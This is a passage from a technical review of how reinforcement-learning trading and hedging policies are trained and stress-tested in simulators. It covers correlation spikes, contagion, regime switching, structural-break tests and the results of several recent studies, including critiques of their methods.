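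If nothing has changed and the current policy is already best, every experiment with another action loses value. Parikh and colleagues therefore compare leaving the policy alone, correcting the simulator from ordinary records, exploring with every unit, and experimenting on a random sample of units for a fixed period. In a simulated fleet of vending machines, no strategy gained more than a few per cent over leaving the policy alone when stocking mistakes cost little. When mistakes were expensive and demand had shifted at only a few machines, with no sign of the shift in the records, correcting the simulator from those records did best. Once the shift had reached many machines, the experiments usually did best.

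A fleet of identical robots could use the same approach by testing faster driving on a few cars while the rest keep to the current policy. Parikh and colleagues cap the loss that the simulator predicts before an experiment begins, and prove that the real loss can exceed the cap only by an amount that depends on the simulator's error for the actions being tested. If the simulator is wrong about fast corners, its estimate of the possible loss from taking them is wrong too, so the cap protects the operator least where the experiment is most useful.

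## When correlations rise together

A fund can break its risk limit while every asset it holds behaves normally, because its risk also depends on how closely the assets move together. If correlations never change in training, a policy can come to depend on them.

### Diversification as a shortcut

Suppose a fund splits its money equally among n assets. Each has a volatility of σ, the standard deviation of its annual return, and every pair has a correlation of ρ. The variance of the fund's return adds up n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, each divided by n²:

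variance = (1/n²)[nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Adding assets shrinks (1 − ρ)/n but does not change ρ. With 20 assets of 20 per cent volatility and a correlation of 0.2, the fund has a volatility of 9.8 per cent, and adding more assets could never bring that below 8.9 per cent. If ρ rises to 0.8, the fund's volatility rises to 18 per cent, even though each asset's volatility is unchanged. A fund with a 12 per cent volatility limit would breach it once ρ passed about 0.33.

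Training with ρ fixed at 0.2 doesn't teach a policy to respond to rising correlations. The policy can meet the limit either by investing everything across 20 assets or by measuring how closely the assets move together and investing less when they converge. Both rules pass in every training episode, but the first is a shortcut that works only while correlations stay low. Randomising the volatilities doesn't expose it. If the simulator draws each asset's volatility independently between 10 and 30 per cent, the high and low draws mostly cancel, and the equally weighted fund's volatility exceeds 12 per cent in fewer than one episode in a thousand.

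Episodes with ρ at 0.8 expose the shortcut, provided the designer applies the limit to them separately. An average over all episodes can hide their results, as it hid policy S's crisis losses. The policy could meet the separate limit by always keeping a third of its money in cash. This lowers its crisis volatility to 12 per cent, but also reduces its return above cash by a third in ordinary years. A policy with memory could stay fully invested until recent returns show the assets moving more closely together, though it would enter each crisis at full exposure.

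### Whether correlations really rise in a crisis

Measured correlations rise when prices swing more widely, even if the link between two markets stays the same. *Extreme Correlation of International Equity Markets* (Longin and Solnik, 2000) gives a simulated example in which the correlation between US and British returns is always 0.5. Splitting the data by the size of the US movement gives a correlation of 0.21 in the calmer half and 0.62 in the wilder half.

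Forbes and Rigobon (1999), in *No Contagion, Only Interdependence*, derive a correction. Suppose a crisis begins in market x, and returns in market y equal a constant plus βx plus noise. When x becomes more volatile, it accounts for more of the movement in y, so the measured correlation rises although β has not changed. If ρᵤ is the measured correlation and δ is the proportional increase in the variance of x, the underlying correlation is

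ρ = ρᵤ / √(1 + δ(1 − ρᵤ²))

If the volatility of x doubles, its variance quadruples and δ is 3. An underlying correlation of 0.5 then shows up as 0.76.

Forbes and Rigobon applied the correction to the Hong Kong crash of October 1997, comparing Hong Kong with 27 other markets. Before the correction, the average correlation was 0.20 in the stable period and 0.53 in the month after the crash began, and 15 markets showed a significant increase. After the correction, the averages were 0.22 and 0.32, and only Italy showed a significant increase. They conclude that the markets had been closely linked all along.

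The crisis period supplied only a month of data, however, and the standard errors of the corrected crisis correlations ran from 0.16 to 0.33, so the test could easily miss a moderate increase. The correction also assumes that shocks travel only from x to y and that no shock hits both markets at once. Rigobon's *Contagion, spillover and interdependence* later reviewed the biases that arise when these assumptions fail. Corsetti, Pericoli and Sbracia's *Some Contagion, Some Interdependence* applied a more general test to the same crash and found contagion in 5 of 17 countries.

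Longin and Solnik avoided the trap by first calculating what a constant correlation would produce. They studied monthly returns from 1959 to 1996 in the five largest stock markets and measured the correlation among returns beyond a threshold. If returns followed a normal distribution, this correlation would shrink as the threshold became more extreme. For the US and Britain, it would be about 0.21 at a threshold of 10 per cent. They found 0.19 for rises beyond that threshold and 0.68 for falls. Using thresholds chosen for each market, the correlation between the US and the other four averaged 0.51 for large falls and 0.12 for large rises. The exact values are uncertain, since Britain had only 19 months with falls beyond 10 per cent, but Longin and Solnik could reject the normal distribution for large falls in all four pairs.

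A fund loses the same money whichever explanation is right, so the dispute matters mainly for building the simulator. Suppose each asset's return is a market-wide movement plus a movement of its own, and the market-wide part makes up a fifth of the variance, so the correlation is 0.2. If only the market-wide part grows and the correlation rises to 0.8, each asset's volatility doubles to 40 per cent and the fund's rises to 36 per cent, twice what it would be if only the correlation changed. A scenario pack should probably contain both versions. Forbes and Rigobon's results support making the market-wide movement larger, and Longin and Solnik's support tightening the links when prices fall.

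### When bonds stopped offsetting shares

The evidence since 2020 is mostly about shares and government bonds. Many investors hold 60 per cent shares and 40 per cent bonds, expecting bonds to rise when shares fall. According to State Street's *Mind on the Market* (2025), the correlation between the two averaged −0.37 over a decade and 0.41 over the next three years. If shares have a volatility of 16 per cent and bonds 6 per cent, that change raises the volatility of a 60/40 portfolio from 9.0 to 10.8 per cent.

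In 2022 shares and bonds fell together. J.P. Morgan's *The importance of volatility and correlation* puts the loss on 60/40 portfolios at 16 per cent, the worst since 2008. SalkunRakentaja's *IMF* (2026), a Finnish news report, cites a Morningstar study of 150 years of data in which this was the only period when a 60/40 portfolio suffered more than an all-share portfolio. The IMF's *Stock-Bond Diversification Offers Less Protection From Market Selloffs* (2026) names the unexpected rise in inflation since 2020 as a key cause.

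Estimates of the current stock-bond correlation differ. Allianz's *When bonds stop hedging equities* gives +0.77 for the period since mid-2022. But Oxford Economics' *Stock bond correlation will become positive again in 2026* (2025) describes a recent collapse from highly positive to negative, which its analysts expected to be temporary. Arnott and Benz, in *Are Bonds Still a Good Diversifier?*, also report that bonds offset shares better in 2025, before a harder start to 2026. Different measurement windows may explain much of the difference. A designer can avoid choosing between the estimates by training on both positive and negative correlations.

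A rule that moves every correlation towards one handles this case badly. To take the share–bond correlation from −0.37 to 0.41, the rule has to move it 57 per cent of the way to one, which also raises a correlation of 0.5 between two shares to about 0.78. In training, bonds would then fail to offset falls in shares only when the other correlations rose too. The rule also can't turn a positive correlation negative, as happened to the share–bond correlation around 2000. A San Francisco Fed chart that Investment Office reproduces shows this change with the signs reversed, because it uses bond yields, which fall when bond prices rise.

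Bank regulators may overlook the same risk. CFR's *Rising Stock-Bond Volatility Correlation Is Undermining Global Risk Models* warns that international bank rules still treat high-grade government debt as a nearly riskless buffer.

### Building a stressed correlation matrix

A correlation matrix lists the correlation of every pair of assets. The designer can't fill it in freely, because some combinations of correlations are impossible. Suppose the designer raises the correlations of asset A with B and with C to 0.9 and leaves the one between B and C at 0.2. Someone who buys one unit each of B and C and sells one unit of A, all with a volatility of 1, then has a variance of

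3 + 2(0.2) − 2(0.9) − 2(0.9) = −0.2

A variance cannot be negative, so the matrix is invalid. A simulator may fail to draw returns from it or replace it with something else without warning.

Blending avoids the problem. The designer takes a valid matrix C, usually an estimate from past returns, and a matrix E in which every pair has the same correlation, and calculates

C′ = (1 − θ)C + θE

where θ is between 0 and 1. As long as E is valid too, which it is for any common correlation from 0 to 1, every portfolio's variance under C′ is a weighted average of two numbers that can't be negative. With θ at 0.75 and every entry of E at 1, a correlation of 0.2 becomes 0.8, as in the example of the 20 assets. The designer can also draw a new θ for each episode, which turns the blend into domain randomisation.

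Blending changes the correlation of every pair, so a designer who wants to change only the share–bond correlations has to edit the matrix directly and repair it if it becomes invalid. A common repair uses the matrix's eigenvalues, each of which is the variance of one combination of the assets. The program sets the negative eigenvalues to zero, rebuilds the matrix and rescales it so that each asset again has a correlation of 1 with itself. In the example with A, B and C, this changes the correlations from 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 to about 0.78, 0.78 and 0.23.

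The repaired matrix is valid, but the repair weakened the two correlations that the designer wanted to stress. Raising the correlation between B and C to 0.62 or more would have made the matrix valid and kept both at 0.9. A designer should therefore check the matrix after any automatic repair.

### Adding joint extremes

High correlations alone do not produce crashes like those Longin and Solnik observed. They calculate that if two returns are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.8, the correlation falls to 0.48 among returns more than one standard deviation from the mean in the same direction, and to 0.14 among those more than four standard deviations away. In a simulator with normal returns, different assets therefore tend to have their largest losses at different times.

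A *copula* describes how assets move together, separately from how much each one moves. The Student-t copula makes joint extremes more common:

1. Draw one normally distributed number for each asset, using the chosen correlation matrix.
2. Draw one positive random number for the whole period and divide every asset's number by its square root. When this shared number is small, all the assets' numbers become extreme together.
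3. Convert each result to a percentile and look up that percentile in the asset's own distribution of returns.

The degrees of freedom control how often the shared number is small. With 6 degrees of freedom and a correlation of 0.5, the probability that one asset has an extreme loss, given that the other does, approaches 17 per cent as the losses become more extreme. For normal returns it approaches zero.

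The Student-t copula produces joint booms as often as joint crashes, but Longin and Solnik found a difference between falls and rises. Other copulas, such as the Clayton, link losses more tightly than gains.

A *vine copula* builds the joint distribution from pairs. For three assets, the designer specifies the dependence between 1 and 2, between 2 and 3, and between 1 and 3 once the return on 2 is known. The designer can choose a different type of copula for each pair and set its correlation anywhere between −1 and 1 without producing an impossible combination, because the later pairs describe only what the earlier ones do not determine.

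### A correlation spike that leaves the fund unchanged

Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Portfolio Optimization Proxies under Label Scarcity and Regime Shifts*, stresses correlations by changing the returns directly:

X′ = (1 − λ)X + λr̄

where X is an asset's return in a given week, r̄ is the average return of all the assets that week, and λ is 0.7. The formula moves each return 70 per cent of the way to the average. It needs no matrix, so it can't produce an invalid one.

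It also leaves the average where it was. An equally weighted fund earns exactly r̄ every week, before and after, so this stress test can never make it fail. Each asset meanwhile becomes less volatile, because the formula removes 70 per cent of its distance from the average. For the 20 assets of the earlier example, the results are:

| | Original returns | Transformed | Transformed and rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
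| Correlation between assets | 0.20 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Volatility of each asset | 20% | 11.1% | 20% |
| Volatility of the equally weighted fund | 9.8% | 9.8% | 17.6% |
| 12% limit | Met | Met | Broken |

A fund that put all its money into one of these assets would break the limit on the original returns but meet it under the "stress". Rescaling each asset's deviations from its own mean to their original volatility fixes this. If the assets differ, as in Chattopadhyay's data, the unscaled formula can make a cautious portfolio riskier, because it pulls bond returns towards an average that includes shares.

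Chattopadhyay used the correlation spike only to evaluate a fixed decision rule, alongside bursts of volatility, sudden jumps and weekly reversals. A composite scenario applies the spike first and then doubles each asset's distance from the average in some weeks. The spike has already cut that distance to 30 per cent of its original size, so doubling it restores only 60 per cent. Most of the stress in the composite comes from the jumps, which move the whole market by about 8 per cent, usually downward.

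In the stress tests, the main model's average Sharpe ratio fell from 1.63 to 1.56 on a partly new set of assets and barely changed on the familiar ones (2.38 and 2.39). Chattopadhyay gives no separate result for the correlation spike. One passage describes this level of testing as "moderate bounds" instead of stress, so it is unclear what the figures measure.

### Policies trained on simulated dependence

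Chattopadhyay's training did include joint extremes. The networks learned to copy the portfolios of an optimiser that minimises CVaR, the average of the worst losses. Only 104 real weeks provided such portfolios, so Chattopadhyay simulated 1,400 more weeks and took about 323 more examples from them. The simulator used a Student-t copula with 6 degrees of freedom, but only for the part of each return that common factors did not explain. The factors, which move many assets at once, followed a normal distribution.

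Some of the networks had extra training phases on the simulated returns to minimise their worst losses, with a bonus for spreading money evenly. On simulated test weeks, these phases reduced the average loss in the worst 5 per cent of weeks from 2.03 to 1.82 per cent for a Bayesian network, which keeps a range of plausible values for its weights, but increased it from 1.55 to 1.70 per cent for an ordinary network. Every network trained on some of the simulated data, so the comparison doesn't show what the copula contributed. The bonus is also a problem because it rewards an even spread whatever the correlations are, which is the diversification shortcut that the unscaled correlation spike cannot expose.

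*Data-Driven Dynamic Portfolio Selection with Vine Copula Simulation and Reinforcement Learning* (Gelissen and Yuan, 2026) comes closer to testing the effect of simulated dependence in training. Gelissen and Yuan fitted a vine copula to three US share indices, three Chinese share funds and a gold fund, with a small neural network that changes the correlation of each of the 21 pairs over time. They then trained policies by reinforcement learning on historical paths, simulated paths or both. When they used both, they trained each policy on 1,000 episodes, 621 of them simulated, followed by one pass through the 61 historical paths.

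Each row of the table averages the portfolios of ten policies, which Gelissen and Yuan tested on 22 months between July 2024 and June 2026. Turnover is the share of the portfolio that changes each month, counting purchases and sales.

| Training | Annual growth | Volatility | Sharpe ratio | Largest fall from a peak | Monthly turnover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical only | 33.1% | 12.1% | 2.44 | 4.8% | 0.60 |
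| Mixed, then historical | 34.1% | 13.2% | 2.31 | 5.8% | 0.35 |
| Simulated, then historical | 32.3% | 15.1% | 1.94 | 7.5% | 0.35 |
| Simulated only | 24.6% | 13.8% | 1.68 | 7.2% | 0.37 |

Mixed training cut turnover by 41.5 per cent, but the policies trained only on history had the lowest volatility and the smallest fall. After a correction for multiple comparisons, mixed training had no significant advantage over any other version on a measure that combines return and risk. The vine apparently also supplied the tail-loss penalty in every version, so the table isolates the effect of the simulated paths, not the whole vine.

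These results don't show how the policies would perform in a crisis. Gelissen and Yuan fitted the vine to historical data and added no stress, and the simulated correlations differed from the historical ones by only 0.04 on average. The test months were also calm, and an equally weighted portfolio never fell more than 5.2 per cent from its peak.

Gelissen and Yuan also bound the loss from using a vine with slightly wrong parameters. For d assets, the relevant error term is at most 8ᵈAᵈ⁻¹ε^(1/(2d−1)), where ε is the largest error in any pair's parameters and A is a constant of at least 1. With seven assets, halving this term requires an ε about 8,000 times smaller. The resulting bound on the distance between the fitted and true distributions is uninformative unless ε is below about 10⁻⁷⁸, so in practice the designer has to test the policy under wrong correlations instead.

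The same simulator could run that test. A vine models each asset's own distribution separately from the dependence between assets, so a designer can raise the correlations in some training paths without reducing volatility, as Chattopadhyay's formula does. The designer would train one group of policies on those paths and another on the same number of unstressed paths, then test both on correlations held out of training, including a change of sign, with a separate risk limit for each scenario.

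## Structural breaks and regime shifts in markets

When shares and bonds fell together in 2022, most funds that relied on one to offset the other already held both. A policy trained on positive and negative correlations in separate episodes never has to detect a switch between them while it holds investments. If the correlation changes partway through an episode, the policy has to detect the change, often from losses it has already made.

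### Breaks, recurring regimes and drift

Markets undergo structural breaks, recurring regimes and slow drift. A structural break is a lasting change that can be dated, such as the end of fixed exchange rates in the early 1970s. Recurring regimes come and go, as when calm periods and panics alternate. Slow drift has no specific date. For example, the cost of trading shares fell gradually over decades.

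Which old data a designer should train on depends on whether the market has undergone a structural break, entered a recurring regime or drifted. Data from before a break may describe a market that no longer exists. Data from an old panic become useful again in the next one. With drift, the newest data are usually the best guide. All three kinds of change can look the same for the first few weeks.

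In 1989 the economist James Hamilton published what became the standard model of recurring regimes, with American booms and recessions as the example. Applied to a fund's monthly return r, it says

rₜ = μ(sₜ) + σ(sₜ)·εₜ

where sₜ is the hidden regime in month t, μ and σ are that regime's average return and volatility, and εₜ is random noise. A *transition matrix* gives the probability of each regime next month, given the regime now. For example:

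| Regime now | Calm next month | Crisis next month |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Crisis | 0.10 | 0.90 |

Suppose a calm market has a 0.02 probability of entering a crisis each month, and a market in crisis has a 0.10 probability of returning to calm. Calm periods last 1/0.02 = 50 months on average and crises last 1/0.10 = 10 months, so the market spends a sixth of its time in crisis. A designer can use these probabilities to generate training episodes that switch regime partway through. If the probability of returning to calm is zero, the same model describes a permanent break.

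### Finding breaks in past data

To build a pack from history, the designer has to know where the breaks were. Gregory Chow's test, from 1960, checks a date that the designer names in advance. It fits a model with k parameters to all n observations, then fits it separately to the data before and after the date. If E is the total squared error of the single fit, and E₁ and E₂ are the errors of the two separate fits, the test statistic is

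F = [(E − E₁ − E₂)/k] / [(E₁ + E₂)/(n − 2k)]

Suppose a model with two parameters is fitted to 60 months of data, and splitting the data reduces the error from 120 to 95. F is then about 7.4. If there were no break, F would exceed 3.2 only 5 per cent of the time, so the designer has good evidence of a break.

That threshold is too low if the designer tries every date and reports the best one, which is the same mistake as backtest overfitting. Donald Andrews later worked out the correction, which raises the threshold to about 5.9 for the best date in the middle 70 per cent of the data.

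Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the idea in 1998 to several breaks at unknown dates. For each possible number of breaks, their method finds the dates that make the total squared error smallest. It adds another break only if the error falls by more than chance would explain. Every segment needs a minimum length, often 15 per cent of the data, so with 40 years of prices the method can't find a break in the last six years. It is useful for building a scenario pack, but it can't detect a break that has just happened while a policy is live.

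### When a new policy changes the market

In 1976 Robert Lucas argued that a relationship estimated under one policy, meaning a rule that a government follows, can disappear under another. This is the *Lucas critique*. Firms and workers set prices and wages based partly on what they expect the government to do. If a central bank tries to exploit a past link between higher inflation and higher employment, people come to expect the inflation and the link disappears. The banks that bought cheap hedges against the Federal Reserve's hypothetical recession were also responding to a new rule.

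A trading policy can itself cause a structural break if it controls enough money. Suppose that in past data prices recovered within a day of every 3 per cent fall, and a large fund trains a policy that buys after each one. Other traders notice and buy earlier, so the pattern disappears. Adding more historical breaks to the scenario pack doesn't help, because the fund wasn't trading in any of them. The simulator needs other traders who respond to the policy. An adversary like the one Spooner and Savani trained against does respond, but it is trained to lower the policy's returns, whereas real traders are trying to make money.

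### Working out the current regime

The same observed prices can call for opposite actions in different regimes. Buying after a 5 per cent fall may work well in a calm market but badly at the start of a crisis. A policy whose only input is today's prices responds the same way in both cases, just as a controller without memory turns a valve the same way whether or not it is wired backwards.

The policy needs a *belief*, the probability of each regime given everything observed so far, which Hamilton's model provides a simple way to calculate. Suppose monthly returns average 1 per cent with a volatility of 3 per cent in the calm regime, and −1 per cent with a volatility of 8 per cent in a crisis. After a long quiet spell, the probability of a crisis this month is about 4 per cent. If the fund then loses 8 per cent, Bayes' rule raises that probability to 47 per cent, because such a loss is much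 more likely in a crisis. If the fund loses another 5 per cent the following month, the probability rises only to 65 per cent, even though the fund is by then down about 13 per cent.

If the regime model is correct, the belief and the visible state together contain all the information from the past that helps predict the future. The designer can calculate the belief with a filter like this one and feed it to the policy, or give the network a memory and let it learn something equivalent. The filter relies on an assumed model of the regimes, which may be wrong, while a network with memory can learn to detect regime changes only from training episodes that contain them.

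### A market maker that kept its limit and lost money

Moret and Lillo (2026), in *Deep Learning of Robust Market Making under Regime-Switching Order Flow*, used a filter. They trained a market maker in a simulated *order book*, the list of outstanding offers to buy and sell. At each price, the oldest offer trades first. A *market order* trades immediately at the best available price. In each unit of simulated time, about 3 new offers, 2.8 cancellations and 0.2 market orders arrive at random, so about one event in 30 is a market order. Only the market maker has a strategy. It keeps at most one offer on each side and can hold between −8 and +8 units. The simulator enforces this limit by withdrawing the market maker's offer to buy at +8 and its offer to sell at −8, so no policy can exceed it.

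The hidden regime sets the share of market orders that are purchases. In the single-regime market, this share is always 50 per cent. In the switching market, each regime has its own share, drawn between 20 and 80 per cent, and lasts about 60 market orders on average. An episode of 100,000 events contains roughly 55 regimes.

When most orders are purchases, buyers keep taking the market maker's offers to sell, so it goes short as the price rises. Moret and Lillo's estimate of the drift implies that a regime with 80 per cent purchases raises the price by about 9 ticks over 60 market orders, where a tick is the smallest possible price change. A market maker stuck with an inventory of −8 for the whole regime would lose about 72 ticks, and when the spread is one tick, it earns only half a tick each time somebody takes its best offer.

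The table shows average profit over 100 episodes, as a percentage of what the single-regime policy earned in its own market.

| Policy | Test market | Average profit | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on a single regime | Single regime | 100% | 10% |
| Trained on a single regime | Switching | −39% | 34% |
| Trained on switching regimes | Switching | 37% | 11% |

In the switching market, the single-regime policy repeatedly reached the holdings limit of ±8, while the policy trained on switching rarely did. The single-regime policy stayed within the limit in every scenario and still lost money, so a hard limit on holdings did not remove the need for a policy that could manage them. Earning 100 per cent in the switching market may never have been possible, since any market maker would find that market harder.

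The policies differed in their inputs and discount factors as well as in whether they trained on regime shifts. The regime-trained policy received two extra inputs, a belief about the current regime and a measure of which of its own offers was likelier to trade next. Moret and Lillo evaluated the training and the extra inputs only together. The difference in discount factors seems to me an equally serious problem. The single-regime policy trained with a factor of 0.97 per event and the regime-trained policy with 0.999. A loss that arrives ten market orders later, or about 300 events, counts for 74 per cent of its size at 0.999 and about 0.01 per cent at 0.97. Later losses on its holdings therefore had little effect on the single-regime policy's training, whatever market it trained in.

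Two of their other results suggest that design choices mattered a lot. A single-regime policy trained with a holdings penalty five times as large lost much less profit as regimes lengthened. When a regime-trained policy could choose from nine pairs of prices instead of six, its average profit during training never rose above zero, whereas with the original six it peaked at 0.097 in the simulator's currency.

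### How the filter forms its belief

The filter considers every possible age of the current regime. For each age it counts the purchases B and sales S since the regime began, and estimates the probability that the next market order is a purchase as

(1 + B) / (2 + B + S)

After eight purchases and two sales, the estimated probability of a purchase is 9/12, or 75 per cent. When a new order arrives, the filter gives more weight to the possible regime ages that predicted it well. It also assigns a 1.7 per cent probability to a new regime having just begun, which matches an average regime length of 60 orders. The policy receives the expected age of the regime and the weighted average of the estimates.

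This filter has an unusually easy task because it assumes the same kind of regime that the simulator produces, so Moret and Lillo also tested the policy on other kinds. The policy stayed profitable on average at every regime length tested, from 15 to 240 market orders. When the average length varied at random from one regime to the next, profit was 6.1 per cent lower than with regimes of the trained length. When successive regimes also tended to push in the same direction, with an 85 per cent chance that the direction stayed the same at each change, profit was 15.8 per cent lower. The test of regime lengths used 100 episodes of 100,000 events, and the other two tests used 50 episodes of 500,000 events.

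These results are encouraging, but the tests stayed close to the training world. The share of purchases was still between 20 and 80 per cent, and orders arrived at the same rates. The regimes also followed a schedule fixed before the episode began and didn't depend on the market maker's actions, so the Lucas critique doesn't arise.

### Sampling the hardest regimes more often

Moret and Lillo then trained the policy further on a pack of 256 scenarios, each a fixed sequence of regimes with its own random seed. Half had regimes of random length and half also had correlated directions. They call the sampling method a *scenario bandit*, after the problem of choosing between slot machines. It resembles Prioritized Level Replay but favours scenarios with poor results instead of surprising ones:

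1. Draw a scenario according to the current weights, run an episode of 5,000 events and update the policy.
2. Calculate the scenario's loss, which is a penalty on holdings minus the final profit. Move its difficulty score 5 per cent of the way towards that loss.
3. Give higher-scoring scenarios more weight, but mix these weights with equal ones. Equal weights make up the whole mixture at first and half of it from the midpoint of training.
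4. Cap every weight at 5 per cent and share the excess among the others.
5. After every 500 episodes, replace the easiest tenth of the pack with new scenarios, each starting at the median difficulty.

A further penalty kept the network's weights close to their starting values, so that the policy would not forget what it had learned.

After 2,000 episodes, average profit had risen by about 14 per cent with random lengths and 17 per cent with correlated directions, and its standard deviation had fallen by about a quarter. The pack contained both kinds of regime, so these results no longer test the policy on unfamiliar ones, and some of the gain came from more training on them. Training with the bandit earned 9.4 and 7.0 per cent more, respectively, than equally long training that sampled scenarios uniformly and replaced them at random. This comparison used one training seed, so chance could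 account for much of the difference.

The description also suggests that the bandit works a little differently than its designers intended. Holding one unit throughout an episode adds 5 to the loss, while a typical profit is around 0.1, so the score depends almost entirely on holdings. Each scenario's score starts at zero and rises whenever the program draws that scenario. In the first 500 episodes, the program would miss about 36 of the 256 scenarios by chance. Those would have the lowest scores, so the first replacement would remove only scenarios that the policy had never tried. Unless the code differs from the description, a better starting score might improve the method. The weighting is also mild. Late in training, a scenario two standard deviations harder than average comes up only about 1.7 times as often as under uniform sampling.

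These profits exclude fees, exchange rebates and the cost of selling whatever the market maker holds at the end. A policy that earns half a tick per trade may be unprofitable after a modest fee, and fees could change the ranking if some policies trade more than others.

### Rearranging the past

A policy trained by replaying real prices gets the same sequence in every episode. In *Regret-Optimized Portfolio Enhancement through Deep Reinforcement Learning and Future Looking Rewards*, Karzanov, Garzón and colleagues (2025) alternated real history with a *block bootstrap*, which cuts the history into blocks and joins randomly chosen ones together. Their policy moved money between shares, government bonds and a 60/40 portfolio of the two. They trained 20 copies for each of three test periods and compared the average with holding the 60/40 portfolio.

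| Test period | Annual return, policy | Annual return, 60/40 | Largest fall, policy | Largest fall, 60/40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the pandemic | 6.4% | 5.6% | 10.8% | 12.2% |
| Pandemic | 12.8% | 10.5% | 26.6% | 21.6% |
| After the pandemic | −0.7% | −2.6% | 20.5% | 22.5% |

The policy earned more in every period but fell further in the pandemic, when protection mattered most. Karzanov and colleagues suggest that its inputs may not have been suited to detecting the crash. The bootstrap could not have helped much with that, because it only rearranges past days. The blocks that worked best covered 70 to 90 per cent of the training data, so even the order of events stayed largely the same.

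### Imagined rewards and recorded next days

Bendatu and Lu (2026), in *Portfolio Reinforcement Learning with Scenario-Context Rollout*, expose a policy to several versions of each day. For each day in the record, their program finds earlier days with similar economic conditions. A model derives possible next-day returns from those conditions, and the program scores the policy's portfolio on a sample of these returns, penalising the worst outcomes.

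Calculating the reward from imagined returns while taking the next state from recorded data creates an inconsistency. In reinforcement learning, the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the estimated value of the state that follows. Suppose the imagined returns average −4 per cent, but the market rose by 1 per cent on the recorded next day. The reward then reflects a loss, while the next state describes a fund that has just made a gain. The program therefore learns values from combinations of reward and next state that never occur. Bendatu and Lu prove that the resulting error in value is at most proportional to the distance between the imagined and real distributions of returns.

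They fix this by also calculating the state that would have followed the average imagined return, and then blending the two values:

target = reward + δ[(1 − β)·V(recorded next state) + β·V(imagined next state)]

Here V is the estimated value, δ is the discount factor and β is between 0 and 1. A larger β removes more of the inconsistency but relies more on an average that may not resemble any scenario. If half the scenarios have an 8 per cent loss and half have no loss, the average is a 4 per cent loss, which occurs in none of them.

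They trained on US shares and exchange-traded funds from 2009 to 2017, used 2018 and 2019 for validation, and tested on 2020 to 2023. They used 31 sets of 10 to 20 assets. The table gives each group's median Sharpe ratio, followed by its median largest fall from a peak.

| Assets | Equal weights | Trained on recorded history | Scenario-context rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volatile shares | 0.62, 45% | 0.62, 42% | 0.78, 24% |
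| Low-volatility shares | 0.09, 34% | 0.08, 34% | 0.64, 16% |
| General shares | 0.44, 42% | 0.44, 41% | 0.90, 17% |
| Market and sector funds | 0.51, 37% | 0.49, 37% | 1.00, 18% |

Reinforcement learning on recorded history did no better than splitting the money equally. A version that drew its scenarios from recent returns did no better either, so generating alternative scenarios was not enough by itself. Moving into cash can't explain the improvement, because that would leave the Sharpe ratio roughly unchanged.

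Intermediate versions show where the gains came from. Across all the assets, using imagined returns for the reward alone cut the median largest fall from 38 to 18 per cent but raised the Sharpe ratio, a measure of return for a given risk, only from 0.46 to 0.51. Extra penalties on trading and portfolio structure raised the ratio to 0.65, and correcting the mismatch raised it to 0.81. The correction left the largest fall almost unchanged, so the protection against large falls came from the scenarios.

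The theory suggests that β controls a smooth trade-off, with the best value somewhere in the middle. For volatile shares, however, the Sharpe ratio was 0.74 at β = 0, 0.53 at 0.25, 0.78 at 0.5 and 0.52 at 0.75, which looks more like noise than a trade-off. If Bendatu and Lu chose 0.5 after seeing these results, the figures for their full method are too high. The 31 sets of assets also cover the same four years, so they are far from 31 independent tests.

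### Realistic scenarios are not always the most useful

*Rethinking Synthetic Scenario Realism* (Hashimoto, Ozaki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether resemblance to real prices is a good way to judge simulated prices used for hedging. A bank that has sold a call option owes the buyer money if a share price or index ends above an agreed level. The bank hedges, or reduces this risk, by holding some of the underlying asset and adjusting the amount as the price moves. Neural networks can learn these adjustments from simulated price paths.

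Hashimoto and colleagues define the *compatibility gap* Γ as the largest difference, over all the strategies a network could learn, between a strategy's risk in the real market and its risk in the simulated one. They prove that

extra real risk ≤ learning error + 2Γ

where the extra risk is measured against the best possible strategy. A simulator can therefore be wrong about anything that doesn't affect the risk of those strategies. It can also match every statistic on a designer's checklist and still have a large gap, if the checklist leaves out something the strategies depend on.

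In a controlled experiment, the "real" market had changing volatility and the simulated one had constant volatility. Both markets stayed fixed across 12 tasks, which varied the option, its agreed price and the trading cost. The estimated gap ranged from 0.0040 to 0.0062 of the initial price, and the typical extra risk from 0.0001 to 0.0014. Tasks with larger gaps generally had more extra risk, although the simulator was equally realistic in all of them. The bound was loose, at about 9 to 100 times the extra risk.

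They then fitted four simulators to Japan's Nikkei 225 index from 2018 to 2022 and tested the trained hedges on prices from January 2023 to February 2026. One simulator, a neural network, was closer to the real data than the constant-volatility model on all eight measures of realism. Hedges trained on the network's paths ranked higher than those trained on the constant-volatility paths in 8 of 12 combinations of task and strategy type, and lower in the other 4. Greater realism seems to have helped more often than not, but it didn't reliably predict which hedges would rank higher.

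The rankings are less certain than they look because the test period contains only about 38 separate 20-day paths. One of the three risk measures averages the worst 5 per cent of outcomes, which is about two paths. Hashimoto and colleagues trained each strategy 50 times, but this does not add market history. A designer also cannot measure the compatibility gap in a real market, because the market's true distribution is unknown.

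### From simulated prices to S&P 500 options

In *Delta-Vega Hedging with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Colombi, Di Francesco and Rossi (2026) trained a hedging policy entirely in simulation and tested it through the pandemic. They fitted a model with changing volatility to S&P 500 option prices on each of 251 trading days in 2018, then trained the policy on 360,000 episodes split equally among the 251 fitted versions of the model. The policy could trade the index and a second, longer-dated option, which gains value when volatility rises.

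Volatility is hidden in this model, but the policy had no memory or filter. Its inputs included the market prices of both options, which rise and fall with the volatility traders expect. If a market price already reflects the regime, a designer can use that price as an input instead of calculating a belief about the regime.

The comparison strategies used the standard Black–Scholes formulas. The *Delta* hedge trades only the index, while the *Delta-Vega* hedge also trades the second option. The table gives the standard deviation of total profit and loss as a percentage of the index's starting value, where lower is better.

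| Test period | Delta | Delta-Vega | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| 2020 | 2.18 | 1.03 | 0.72 |
| 2021 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 2022, to July | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| All | 1.17 | 0.56 | 0.48 |

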